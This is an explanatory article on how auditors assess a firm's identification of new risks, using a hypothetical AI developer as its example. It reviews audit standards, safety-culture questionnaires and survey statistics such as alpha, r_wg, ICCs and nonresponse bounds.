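# Employee surveys and other tools for auditing how a firm identifies new sources of risk

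## What an auditor needs to find out, and why policies do not show it

Risk identification means finding and describing possible harms, which a firm does before estimating how likely they are or choosing safeguards. An audit of risk identification tests how well the firm does this, and above all whether it looks for new sources of risk, meaning ways of causing serious harm that are not on its current list of risks. Auditors use staff questionnaires, interviews, observation and dated internal records. Most of what is known about these tools comes from nuclear power, oil, aviation, hospitals and banking.

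Frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level, are a newer subject for such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors test these companies' models and also examine each company as a whole, including how it makes decisions and its safety culture. It argues that an auditor who correctly judges one product to be well run can still be wrong about the company.

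### Audits, criteria and assurance

ERA's *Audit*, a page from the European Union's railway agency, gives the definition used by ISO, the international standards body. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow several kinds of criteria, or benchmarks, including legal requirements, published standards, and the firm's own policies. The choice of criteria determines much of the result in advance. If the criterion is the firm's rule that it will review its risks every quarter, the firm passes by holding four meetings a year, regardless of what people discuss in them.

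Under the ISO wording in ERA's *Audit evidence*, evidence can be a record, a statement of fact or other information, if it is relevant to the audit criteria and someone can verify it. An employee's statement in an interview can therefore count as evidence, but the auditor has to find a way to check it.

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to the people who rely on it. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an accountants' standard for audits of matters other than past financial results, distinguishes two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion, for example that the firm's risk identification meets the criteria. For limited assurance the auditor does less, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether anything came to light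 that suggests a serious misstatement. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels.)

Limited assurance is poorly suited to auditing how a firm identifies new risks. A statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention gives little comfort about a danger nobody has noticed. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so a list of risks that leaves out a serious one is in principle misstated, but it is hard to show that anything is missing.

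### Three questions about the search

ISO defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks", a definition reproduced in the drilling industry's glossary, in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Identification*. The process covers the sources of a risk, the events that might follow, their causes and their consequences, and it can draw on past data, theory and expert opinion. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) puts this step before analysis, evaluation and treatment, so a danger that people miss here gets no estimate, owner or safeguard, however good the later steps are.

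In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk identification for AI developers into classifying risks already described in the literature, searching for unknown ones, and modelling how each could lead to harm. They also note that the companies' own safety policies lack systematic risk identification. Their example of a new risk factor is the length of text a model can take in at once. A risk assessment might consider only the dangerous biology that a model learns in training. Once a model can read very long documents, it may pick up the same knowledge from material a user supplies, and the assessment no longer covers the danger.

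An auditor who wants to know whether a firm would catch something like this has three things to find out:

- Does the firm have a process for finding new risks?
- Do people use it?
- Does it find the risks that matter?

Consider a hypothetical AI developer, Tarnwell, with 1,000 staff, 40 of them in safety roles. Tarnwell keeps a risk register, which is a dated list of the risks it has recognised, with an owner and a planned response for each. Its policy requires a review of the register every quarter. The policy shows that a process exists, and minutes of four reviews last year that record names, arguments and decisions are fair evidence that people use it. Suppose the reviews added five risks, all of which had already appeared in other developers' publications. The auditor would learn that Tarnwell reads what its competitors publish, but not whether it would notice a danger that no competitor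 had written about.

Policies show only whether a process exists. ISO classes a policy as a control, meaning a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls do not always have the intended effect. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Culture* (1991), a group of the agency's expert advisers similarly wrote that good practices at nuclear plants are not enough if staff apply them mechanically. The group expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it described what an outsider should be able to see in a sound organisation and added questions for self-examination, which were not meant as a yes-or-no checklist.

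### Chernobyl: a flaw that engineers had already seen

The experts had in mind the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The same group re-examined the accident in a 1992 report for the IAEA and found that many requirements of a sound safety culture "seem to have existed in regulations, but these were not enforced".

The danger was known by 1983, when observations at Ignalina, a plant with the same type of reactor, showed that pushing in the control rods to shut the reactor down could increase the reaction instead of damping it. Nobody corrected the design or took other precautions, and nobody followed up any warning that went out to other plants. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to design problems, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know its cause. In ISO's terms, the Soviet industry had found the risk without recognising it, so an auditor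 who asked only whether anyone had noticed the flaw would have passed the industry.

The group's own first report also shows that even leading specialists can be misled when they take an organisation's account of its own rules on trust. In that report, published in 1986, the group drew on what Soviet experts had presented at a meeting in Vienna and put most of the blame on the operators. Among other things, it said they had broken a rule against running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power. There was no such rule, as the group acknowledged six years later in the IAEA report of 1992, although there should have been.

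### Signs of an active search

A financial auditor who doubts a stock ledger can count the goods in the warehouse. An auditor who doubts a firm's risk register has no similar way to check it for dangers that nobody has discovered. Comparing the register with published catalogues of risk, such as the AI Risk Repository that Campos and colleagues recommend to developers, is worthwhile, but it reveals only omissions that somebody else has already identified. An accident would reveal one missing danger, but too late to help.

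The auditor is left to examine how the firm searches for new risks. The IAEA experts took this approach in 1991, reasoning that attitudes are intangible but have effects an outsider can see. The four most important signs are that staff raise doubts, the doubts reach people with the authority to act, new entries appear in the risk register before incidents, and the firm consults outsiders. These signs are indirect, so a firm could show all four and still miss the most important danger.

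Staff are more willing to talk openly about problems when they think the firm handles safety well, according to *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*. Close-knit teams can become less open. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away until failure becomes "unthinkable or at least unspeakable". An auditor therefore cannot tell from a count of complaints whether a team with no recorded doubts has little to worry about or may have learned to keep quiet.

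At Tarnwell, 960 people work outside safety roles, and some of them will see a problem before any specialist does. An engineer working on document uploads might be the first to wonder what a model could learn from a long enough file. That question has to get from a team chat to someone who can delay a launch, and the auditor can trace it message by message. If a manager with the right authority considered the question and wrote down why the launch should go ahead, the process worked, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. The Ignalina warning did not receive that kind of answer.

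The dates in a risk register help show whether a firm searches for new risks or only reacts to incidents. An entry suggests searching if it predates any incident, at the firm or elsewhere, and reacting if it was added a week after one. This test is easy to game, since a vague entry such as "misuse of the model" will predate almost anything. An entry therefore counts as evidence of searching only if it describes a source, an event and a consequence specifically enough that a reader could have acted on it.

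The IAEA report said that independent technical review would "surely" have exposed the reactor's design flaws. That judgement relies on hindsight, but it is reasonable given how many people already knew part of the problem. The task a firm gives outsiders matters as much as whether it consults them. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which people probe an AI system for harmful behaviour without a fixed list of categories. They want outside teams to take part, with enough time, expertise and access, and a promise that the developer will not suppress their findings. If Tarnwell hires specialists only to test for risks already on its register, it will learn more about those risks but very little about any that are missing.

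### Safety culture and safety climate

Most of these signs depend on how people behave when no rule tells them what to do. Safety culture is the usual name for the shared assumptions and habits behind that behaviour, though banks call it risk culture. The IAEA's advisory group introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and defined it five years later as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensures nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". It has two parts, a framework that managers are responsible for and the way staff respond to it. An auditor can read much of the framework in documents but needs other evidence to find out how staff respond.

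Researchers have never agreed on a definition of safety culture. Van Nunen, Reniers and Ponnet (2022), in *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach*, complain that people use the term to mean whatever suits their agenda, and so blame "the safety culture" whenever a firm has accidents. Their own definition includes equipment, procedures and behaviour, which an observer can see, as well as values and perceptions, which an observer cannot.

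Safety climate is a narrower and older concept. It is what staff say at a given time about how their firm treats safety, and it is measured with a questionnaire. The idea goes back to a 1980 study by Dov Zohar, who gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 Israeli factories. Zohar defined climate as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment" (quoted in Judge, Mosher and Simpson, *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*), where "molar" means taken as a whole. Workers in the same factory tended to agree with one another, and factories with a better climate tended to have safety programmes that inspectors rated as more effective.

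Many writers use "safety climate" and "safety culture" interchangeably. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* records that others treat climate as one part of culture. The distinction matters to an auditor because culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", as Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser, put it in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, and people cannot report in a questionnaire an assumption they do not know they hold. A good climate score may also concern the wrong kind of danger. Van Nunen and colleagues separate frequent accidents with small effects from rare ones with severe effects, and staff who rightly praise their firm's handling of the first kind may have no view on the second.

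The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, got beneath what people say by looking for conflicts between an organisation's stated values and its actual practice, then working out what drives the practice. Suppose Tarnwell's policy lets any employee ask for a launch to be delayed, and nobody has asked in three years. The policy alone suggests openness. Comparing it with the record gives the auditor something to investigate, although the explanation could be innocent.

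### The tools

Because every method has its own weaknesses, van Nunen and colleagues recommend triangulation, which means checking a conclusion against several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. An auditor has five main tools for examining how a firm identifies risks.

| Tool | What the auditor learns | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How many staff say they can raise doubts and get a response | Do people use the process? |
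| Open question on risks | Which dangers staff see, for comparison with the register | Does the process find the risks that matter? |
| Interview | What became of a particular doubt, and why | Do people use the process, and where do doubts stop? |
| Observation | How people in a meeting respond when someone disagrees | Do people use the process in earnest? |
| Records | When someone first noted a risk, and who acted on it | Does a process exist, and do new entries come before incidents? |

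## What safety questionnaires ask

A safety questionnaire is a set of short statements or questions, called items, which staff answer on a fixed scale. The four most relevant to risk identification were developed in hospitals, an office furniture company and banks. They were designed to measure teamwork, openness and the standing of risk management, so an auditor who uses one needs to know how many of its items concern the search for new risks.

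### From an idea to a score

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether people at Tarnwell, the hypothetical AI developer, look for trouble early. The auditor has to ask about things an employee could notice, such as whether a team discusses what might go wrong before a launch. Asking people directly whether they look for trouble early would reveal little, because they understand "early" and "trouble" differently and nearly everyone would say yes. Each thing the auditor asks about becomes an item. Several items on one theme form a scale, and a person's score on it is usually the average of their answers.

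Some items are worded negatively, so agreement points to a problem. The analyst reverses their scores before averaging, which on a seven-point scale turns a 2 into a 6. Mixing positive and negative items reduces the effect of people who tick the same column down the page. Instead of an average, the analyst can report the percentage of staff who gave a favourable answer. Managers find that easier to read, but it hides the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree".

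### The Safety Organizing Scale and high-reliability theory

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, turned something close to "people here look for trouble early" into nine items for hospital nurses. They drew on research into high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous technology under pressure with very few errors. The classic cases are aircraft carrier flight decks and nuclear power plants. Researchers attributed their records to five habits among front-line staff, which they called collective mindfulness:

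- Preoccupation with failure: staff expect surprises and discuss in advance what could go wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify: they question assumptions and received wisdom.
- Sensitivity to operations: they keep one another informed about the human and organisational conditions that affect safety.
- Commitment to resilience: they catch and contain errors before serious harm follows.
- Deference to expertise: in a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

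Preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify matter most for identifying risks, because they lead people to look for dangers in advance and to doubt their existing list of dangers. The theory rests largely on case studies of organisations with good records, which cannot show whether organisations with bad records had the same habits.

Nurses rate how far each item describes their unit, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("to a very great extent"). A typical item is "We spend time identifying activities we do not want to go wrong." The items use "we" because Vogus and Sutcliffe wanted to measure the practice of a whole unit. Seven experts reviewed the items and 45 nurses tried them out. In the main study, 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 hospitals responded.

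Four of the nine items concern colleagues' skills and expertise, two concern learning from mistakes, and only three are forward-looking. The nurses rated themselves highest on pooling expertise in a patient crisis, with an average of 5.86. Their lowest average, 4.29, was for one of the forward-looking items, discussing alternatives to normal ways of working.

### Edmondson's psychological safety scale

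Noticing a danger does little good if people keep it to themselves. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) developed a seven-item scale for psychological safety, the belief within a team that members can raise doubts or admit errors without being punished. She observed eight team meetings and held 17 interviews at an office furniture manufacturer, and based the items on what people told her. She then surveyed the company's teams, and 427 people in 51 teams responded. One item reads "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues." Three of the seven are negatively worded, including one about mistakes being held against people.

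No item on the scale mentions danger, so a team could get a perfect score even if it spent every meeting on sales targets. The scale measures a condition that makes it easier to raise risks, and an auditor should report the score as a measure of that condition.

Edmondson's questionnaire also had a seven-item scale for learning behaviour, which is less famous but more useful for this purpose. Its items cover whether people speak up to test assumptions, and whether the team seeks new information that changes its plans and invites outsiders to present what they know. These are all part of searching for new risks, although Edmondson was studying how teams improve their work in general.

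### Do the items belong together?

An average of several answers means something only if the items have something in common. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, estimates reliability in the sense of internal consistency:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much answers differ from person to person. If answers to the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. Alpha moves towards 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others, because the total score then varies much more. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70.

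When all items have the same variance, the formula becomes simpler, with r as the average correlation between pairs of items:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Edmondson published the 21 correlations between her seven items, and they average 0.395. The simpler formula gives 2.77 / 3.37, or 0.82, which matches the alpha she reported. Fourteen items with the same average correlation would reach 0.90, while two would reach only 0.57. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related, but a high alpha is hard to reach with very few items. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, caution against measuring a whole dimension with one question, as some financial firms have done to keep surveys short. *SOPS® Hospital Survey*, a guidance page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), allows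 hospitals to shorten the survey by leaving out whole dimensions, but they must keep every item in the dimensions they use.

A scale can have a high alpha without measuring what it is named for. Asking one question in nine slightly different ways would produce an alpha close to 1. The Safety Organizing Scale has an alpha of 0.88, probably in part because its items overlap. One item is about learning from mistakes, and another is about how the unit could have prevented them.

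Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that each group reflects one underlying thing, called a factor. An item's loading shows how closely it follows its factor, with values near 1 meaning closely and values near 0 meaning hardly at all. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers derive the groups from the answers, while in confirmatory factor analysis they choose a grouping beforehand and test how well it fits the answers.

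Nurses who like their manager might rate everything highly. To test for this, Vogus and Sutcliffe added items on trust in the manager and commitment to the unit, then used confirmatory factor analysis. Treating safety organizing, trust and commitment as three separate factors gave a score of 0.964 on a standard index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good. Treating them as one factor gave only 0.694, so the scale measures something other than how much nurses like their manager.

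The nine safety items formed a single factor, with loadings from 0.56 to 0.72, even though the theory behind them has five parts. A single score is convenient for researchers, but auditors have to read the answers item by item. A unit that shares expertise well but never questions its routines can get the same score as a unit with the opposite pattern.

Factor analysis is also limited to the questions someone thought to ask. If no question concerns unfamiliar dangers, no factor for them can appear, yet the questionnaire can still pass every statistical test.

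### The US hospital survey

AHRQ published its Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture in 2004, and thousands of hospitals have used it. The current version, from 2019, has 32 items in ten dimensions, plus an overall safety rating and a question on how many events the respondent has reported. The dimensions are teamwork, staffing, organisational learning, response to error, support from supervisors, support from hospital management, communication about error, openness, reporting, and handovers of patients and information. One item is "We are informed about errors that happen in this unit." AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* lists all the questions.

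Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues describe developing the new version in *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*. They interviewed 56 hospital staff about how they understood draft items, and ran a final pilot with 4,345 respondents in 25 hospitals. Alpha ranged from 0.67, for staffing and work pace, to 0.89, for communication about error. They kept the staffing items despite the low alpha because they considered the subject too important to drop. Confirmatory factor analysis reasonably supported the ten dimensions.

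An earlier pilot in 44 hospitals showed how much wording affects scores. Sorra and colleagues randomly gave staff in the same units either the old survey or a draft of the new one. Scores on the draft averaged 17 percentage points higher. They revised the items again, and in the final pilot most new scores were still higher, by about seven points. An auditor who compares two firms, or one firm in two different years, should use identical questions.

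Little of the survey is about looking for new dangers. Ten of its 32 items concern errors or problems that have already happened, ten concern teamwork, staffing and handovers, and six concern support from supervisors and management. Four are about speaking up, which also matters, but only once someone has noticed something. One of the remaining two is about whether the unit evaluates the changes it makes. The other is about whether it regularly reviews its work processes, and this is the only item clearly about looking for problems.

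Some of the items the developers dropped would have helped an auditor assess how a hospital identifies risks. One asked whether hospital managers regularly walk around the units to ask staff about patient safety issues, and only 44% of pilot respondents answered favourably. Another asked whether staff are encouraged to suggest ways to improve safety. According to the *Listing of pilot survey items dropped from the final HSOPS 2.0*, the reasons for the cuts included expert advice, statistical performance and overlap with other items. Those are sensible reasons to shorten a general survey, but the cuts made it less suited to finding out whether anyone actively looks for risks.

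### A risk-culture scale for banks

Sheedy and Griffin used the Macquarie University Risk Culture Scale, which they had helped develop for financial firms. It had 22 questions in 2014 and later 18, divided among four factors. "Valued" covers whether risk management has real standing in the firm, and "manager" covers whether a person's immediate boss sets a good example. "Proactive" covers whether people identify and deal with risks early. "Avoidance" covers whether they ignore problems or play them down, so a low score is good. One avoidance item is "senior leaders don't want to hear about bad news".

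The scale's developers drew on published accounts of bank failures, industry literature and interviews with specialists. They tested it on more than 10,000 employees of three large banks and found the same four factors in each. Sheedy and Griffin asked separately about policies, training, pay and other formal structures. Answers about structures correlated with answers about culture but were distinct from them, so a questionnaire can identify a bank whose staff think well of its policies and poorly of how people treat risk.

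The five "proactive" items come closer to risk identification than anything in the hospital survey, but one of them, "for us, analysing risk events is very useful", measures respondents' opinion of studying past events.

Researchers also disagree about what a high score means. Power, Ashby and Palermo, in research that Sheedy and Griffin discuss, objected to surveys built on the assumption that more risk management is always better. They argued for balance because constant questioning can paralyse a firm. Sheedy and Griffin replied that excessive caution is unlikely to be a problem in banks except just after a crisis, because shareholders gain from high risk. Their reply is persuasive for banks, but an auditor in another industry would have to check whether the same incentives apply.

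### How few items concern unfamiliar dangers

| Instrument | Items | Main subjects | Items about looking for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Organizing Scale | 9 | Sharing expertise, learning from mistakes, looking ahead | 3 |
| Psychological safety scale | 7 | Whether team members can speak up and take risks with one another | 0 |
| US hospital survey, version 2.0 | 32 | Errors, working conditions, managers, speaking up | 1 |
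| Macquarie risk-culture scale | 18 | Standing of risk management, managers' example, avoidance, early action | Up to 5 |

By this fairly generous count, at most nine of the 66 items concern looking for problems. None of the 48 items in the first three instruments is about dangers missing from the organisation's own list.

Vogus and Sutcliffe similarly wrote in 2007 that earlier measures of safety culture mostly covered leaders, procedures, open communication, and the reporting and handling of errors, and paid less attention to what front-line staff do to keep patients safe. This emphasis suits hospitals fairly well, because falls and wrong doses are familiar harms, and a hospital needs managers who take them seriously and staff who follow procedures and report mistakes. It suits a frontier AI developer less well, because nobody may have described some of the worst dangers yet.

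A longer questionnaire may not solve this. *Assessing safety climate in acute hospital settings* compares five hospital questionnaires, which range from 9 items (the Safety Organizing Scale) to 60. An auditor of a company like Tarnwell will probably have to write some new items.

### Ten illustrative items for an AI developer

The items below are untested examples. The first five are attitude items, a term used loosely here to include perceptions of what a team usually does. Staff would answer on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

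1. My team sets aside time to ask what our risk register might be missing.
2. When a model does something we cannot explain, my team tries to find out why.
3. I feel free to raise a concern that I cannot yet support with data.
4. In launch reviews, people ask which dangers our tests would fail to detect.
5. People here treat questions about unlikely harms as a waste of time. (Reverse-scored)

The other five are event items, which cover whether particular things happened in the past three months. Staff would answer "yes", "no" or "don't know".

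| Illustrative event item | Where the auditor could look |
|---|---|
| 6. I raised a risk that was not on the register. | Messages, tickets and the register as it stood on that date |
| 7. Someone with the authority to delay a launch replied to a risk I had raised. | The reply and its date |
| 8. I attended a meeting whose main purpose was to look for new risks. | Calendar entries and notes |
| 9. I reported model behaviour that I could not explain. | The incident or bug tracker |
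| 10. I changed a test, design or plan because of a risk that a colleague raised. | Version history and review comments |

Each item should cover only one thing. If an item says "I saw something odd and reported it," an employee who saw something and stayed silent would give the same answer as one who saw nothing. Before a full survey, the auditor should ask a few employees from different teams to explain each item in their own words. AHRQ recommends leaving the word "culture" out of the survey's title in the United States, because some respondents thought it referred to ethnicity and race. The word "risk" could cause similar confusion at Tarnwell, where a lawyer may think of lawsuits and an engineer may think of server failures.

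The auditor would then need a pilot to check alpha and the factor structure of the attitude items. Alpha is a poor test for the event items because the answers may be only weakly related even if all of them are accurate. For example, someone who reports strange model behaviour may not have attended a meeting about new risks. Reporting each event item separately is better.

### Why an auditor can check an event

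Suppose 90% of Tarnwell's staff agree with "I feel free to raise concerns". The auditor can find almost nothing in the company's records to confirm or contradict an individual answer. An employee who has never had a concern can honestly agree, and so can one who raises concerns every week and gets no reply. Others may agree because they are afraid to say otherwise.

The survey item "In the past three months I raised a risk that was not on the register" describes an act with a date, some content and usually a recipient. At a company that works largely in writing, that act will often have left a written record. If the survey is anonymous, the auditor cannot match individual answers to messages but can still compare totals. Suppose 60 people answer yes and a search of tickets and team chats finds 12 such risks. The auditor can then investigate whether several people raised the same risk, whether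 some raised risks aloud, whether some counted a risk they raised five months ago, and whether doubts are getting lost before anyone writes them down.

An item can describe behaviour and still be hard to check. Vogus and Sutcliffe call their scale behavioural because its items describe what nurses do, but a nurse who says that her unit discusses mistakes "to a great extent" has given no date or number that anyone could look up. The best available check on such an item is to ask someone else. Edmondson checked her learning-behaviour scale this way, giving a similar questionnaire to managers outside each team who received its work. The teams' averages correlated at 0.60 with the outsiders' averages, which is fairly good agreement but leaves plenty of room for a team to misjudge itself.

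Event items have weaknesses of their own. A count has no obviously good direction, because many reports can mean either many problems or staff who are quick to report them. The hospital survey includes one such item, which asks how many patient safety events the respondent has reported in the past 12 months. In the pilot, Sorra and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a hospital's result on this question and its score on any of the ten dimensions. With only 25 hospitals, they could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result gives an auditor no reason to assume that a firm with good attitude scores also has staff who report a lot. (Whether either kind of answer predicts accidents is a separate matter.)

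People also need to know enough to answer. On the two hospital items about how often mistakes are reported, 35% of pilot respondents chose "does not apply or don't know", and most of them had no contact with patients. Item 6 in the illustrative list has a similar problem, since an employee who has never seen Tarnwell's register cannot tell whether a risk is on it. The auditor could instead ask employees whether they raised any risk, have them describe it in a sentence, and then check the register for it. If many of the 960 people outside safety roles answer "don't know" to item 6, the auditor should find out whether they can see the register.

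## How individual answers become a finding about the firm

A questionnaire collects the opinions of individuals, but an audit finding is about a team or a whole firm. Auditors usually bridge the two by averaging the answers. Suppose two ten-person teams at Tarnwell rate the statement "My team sets aside time to ask what our risk register might be missing" on a five-point scale. In one team everybody answers 3. In the other, five people answer 1 and five answer 5. Both teams average 3, although nobody in the second team gave that answer.

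### Agreement within a team

An average describes a group only if its members broadly agree. The best-known measure of agreement is r_wg, which O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, compares with seven alternatives. For a single item the formula is:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, and σ² is the variance expected if people picked answers at random, with every option equally likely. With A answer options, σ² = (A² − 1) / 12, which is 2 on a five-point scale.

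Suppose two people in a team of nine answer 3, five answer 4 and two answer 5. The variance is 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5 / 2, or 0.75. *Data Aggregation in Team Research* (Nijstad, Homan and colleagues, 2025) classes values from 0.71 to 0.90 as strong agreement. If all nine had given the same answer, r_wg would be 1.

For the divided team of ten, r_wg is about −1.2. Some researchers reset negative values to zero, but O'Neill warns that this discards information, because a negative value suggests that a group has split into opposing camps. Low agreement can also come from one person. Nijstad and colleagues give the example of a team member who rates psychological safety far lower than everyone else does, perhaps because the others exclude that person. An auditor would want to know whether that person had raised an unwelcome doubt.

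Researchers often want an r_wg of at least 0.70 before they use a team's average. O'Neill traces this threshold to little more than a phone call in 1987. It is also easier to reach with a long scale, because the usual multi-item version of r_wg rises with the number of items, much as Cronbach's alpha does. Suppose the variance averages 1.5 on a five-point scale, which is close to random answering. One item gives an r_wg of 0.25, five items give 0.63 and ten give 0.77, although the level of agreement is the same in all three cases. An auditor should therefore report agreement for each item separately.

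Agreement can also be high because people answer alike throughout the company. If nearly everyone at Tarnwell politely ticks "agree", any ten employees will look like a team that agrees, even if they have never met. Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015), in *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, examined student teams and randomly generated "pseudo teams", and found that commonly accepted values of r_wg can reflect such "pseudo-agreement".

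Some items do not need agreement among team members. Nijstad and colleagues require it only for things that all members should experience in much the same way, such as how well the team sticks together. They do not require it for measures that a researcher builds from facts about individuals, such as the spread of ages. An event item like "I raised a risk that was not on the register" records a fact about one person. If only one member of a team of 20 says yes, the auditor should follow up that answer rather than treat it as an error because the others said no.

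### Differences between teams

Intraclass correlations, or ICCs, show how far answers depend on which team people belong to. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that is associated with team membership:

ICC(1) = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams)

ICC(2) estimates how reliably the averages distinguish one team from another. If k people answer in each team:

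ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

This is the simplified formula for alpha, with people in place of items, so a team's average becomes more reliable as more of its members answer.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* reports all three statistics for 3,654 staff at 546 Swedish pharmacies. For safety climate, agreement within a pharmacy averaged 0.88, ICC(1) was 0.15 and ICC(2) was 0.50. Colleagues gave similar answers, but about half of the variation among the pharmacies' averages was noise, so a ranking of pharmacies would have been unreliable. For a scale about recognising stress, agreement averaged 0.68 but ICC(1) was only 0.04, so the answers contained very little information about the pharmacy.

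In hospitals, too, most of the variation is among people who work together. In *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, Sorra and Dyer (2010) analysed answers to the original version of the US hospital survey from 50,513 people in 2,267 units at 331 hospitals. On average, about 10% of the variation in answers to an item was associated with the unit and 5% with the hospital. An auditor is therefore likely to learn more from comparing teams than from a single score for the whole firm.

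Averages can still be informative when ICC(1) is this low, if enough people answer. The units had 22 respondents on average, which gives an ICC(2) of 0.71 when ICC(1) is 0.10. Eight respondents would give only 0.47.

Shared views within teams also affect sampling. If an auditor surveys a few whole teams to save time, the answers within each team partly repeat one another. With an ICC(1) of 0.10, 22 people from one team provide about as much information as seven people chosen at random from the whole company.

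A low ICC(1) at Tarnwell could mean that its teams are similar or that members of each team disagree with one another. The auditor can tell these apart by also looking at r_wg. To learn how much the answers depend on working at Tarnwell rather than at another developer, the auditor would need results from many developers.

### People who do not answer

Suppose 700 of Tarnwell's 1,000 staff answer the survey, and 82% of them, or 574 people, say they feel free to raise a concern that they cannot yet support with data. Without any information about the other 300, the auditor can conclude only that the share among all staff is between 57.4% (574 of 1,000), if none of the 300 would have agreed, and 87.4% (874 of 1,000), if all of them would have.

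More generally, if R is the response rate and F is the favourable share among people who answer, the limits are:

- lowest possible share = R × F
- highest possible share = R × F + (1 − R)

The distance between the limits is the share of people who did not answer, so a larger company with the same response rate would have limits just as far apart. Survey reports often give a margin of error instead, which for Tarnwell's 700 answers would be about three percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in a random sample, and people who choose whether to answer are not a random sample.

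Response rates vary widely. The average rate in 1,014 surveys from management and applied psychology journals rose from 53% in 2010 to 68% in 2020, according to *Survey response rates* by Holtom, Baruch and colleagues (2022). Journal reviewers often object to low rates, so unpublished surveys probably have lower rates. The average in AHRQ's 2024 hospital results was 52%, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Rates at the hospitals Sorra and Dyer studied ranged from 6% to 100%. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*, a guide for hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, recommends a minimum of 30%.

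The table shows what these rates would mean if 82% of the people who answered were favourable.

| Response rate | Example | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Recommended minimum in New South Wales | 24.6% | 94.6% |
| 52% | Average in the 2024 US hospital results | 42.6% | 90.6% |
| 68% | Average in published research, 2020 | 55.8% | 87.8% |
| 90% | An unusually good result | 73.8% | 83.8% |

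At the recommended minimum, the survey alone cannot show whether most staff are favourable.

The limits are extreme cases, and one way an auditor can make them more useful is to work out what the silent staff would have to think for a conclusion to hold. If the audit criterion were that 75% of Tarnwell's staff feel free to raise concerns, the company would meet it only if at least 59% of the 300 silent staff agreed. The auditor could then approach a random sample of the 300. If half of the sample agreed, the best estimate for the whole company would be about 72%, and Tarnwell would narrowly fail.

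Holtom and colleagues cite research suggesting that executives respond to surveys less often because they have little time and receive many requests, and that some people distrust online surveys because their answers may not stay private. Staff with that worry plausibly have more to criticise, so their silence would make the results too favourable. But contented staff may also see no reason to respond, so the auditor should not assume which way the results are biased. Repeated reminders may not help much. In one analysis that Holtom and colleagues discuss, web surveys with three to five reminders had lower response rates, although researchers may have sent more reminders because few people were replying.

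The auditor should also compare response rates between teams. Tarnwell could have a 70% response rate overall even if none of its 40 safety staff answered, since they would be only 40 of the 300 people who didn't respond.

### A poor result that disappears in the average

Even if everyone answers, a small group has little effect on the company's score. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has 40 safety staff, and 12 of them (30%) say they feel free to raise concerns, compared with 808 of the other 960 people (84%). The company's score is 82%, two points lower than if the safety staff had been as favourable as everyone else. Most readers would ignore that difference, although it comes from a serious problem among the people whose main job is to look for danger.

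For this reason the auditor should report results separately for safety staff and any other groups likely to notice new sources of risk, such as the engineers who run a model's first tests. The auditor should choose these groups before seeing any results. Among 50 small teams, a few will look bad by chance, and an auditor who looks for the worst scores could mistake them for evidence of a real problem.

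Small groups also give imprecise results. Analysts often express this imprecision as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the underlying value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The table uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages.

| Group | Favourable answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff outside safety roles | 808 of 960 | 84% | 82% to 86% |
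| All safety staff | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| One team | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

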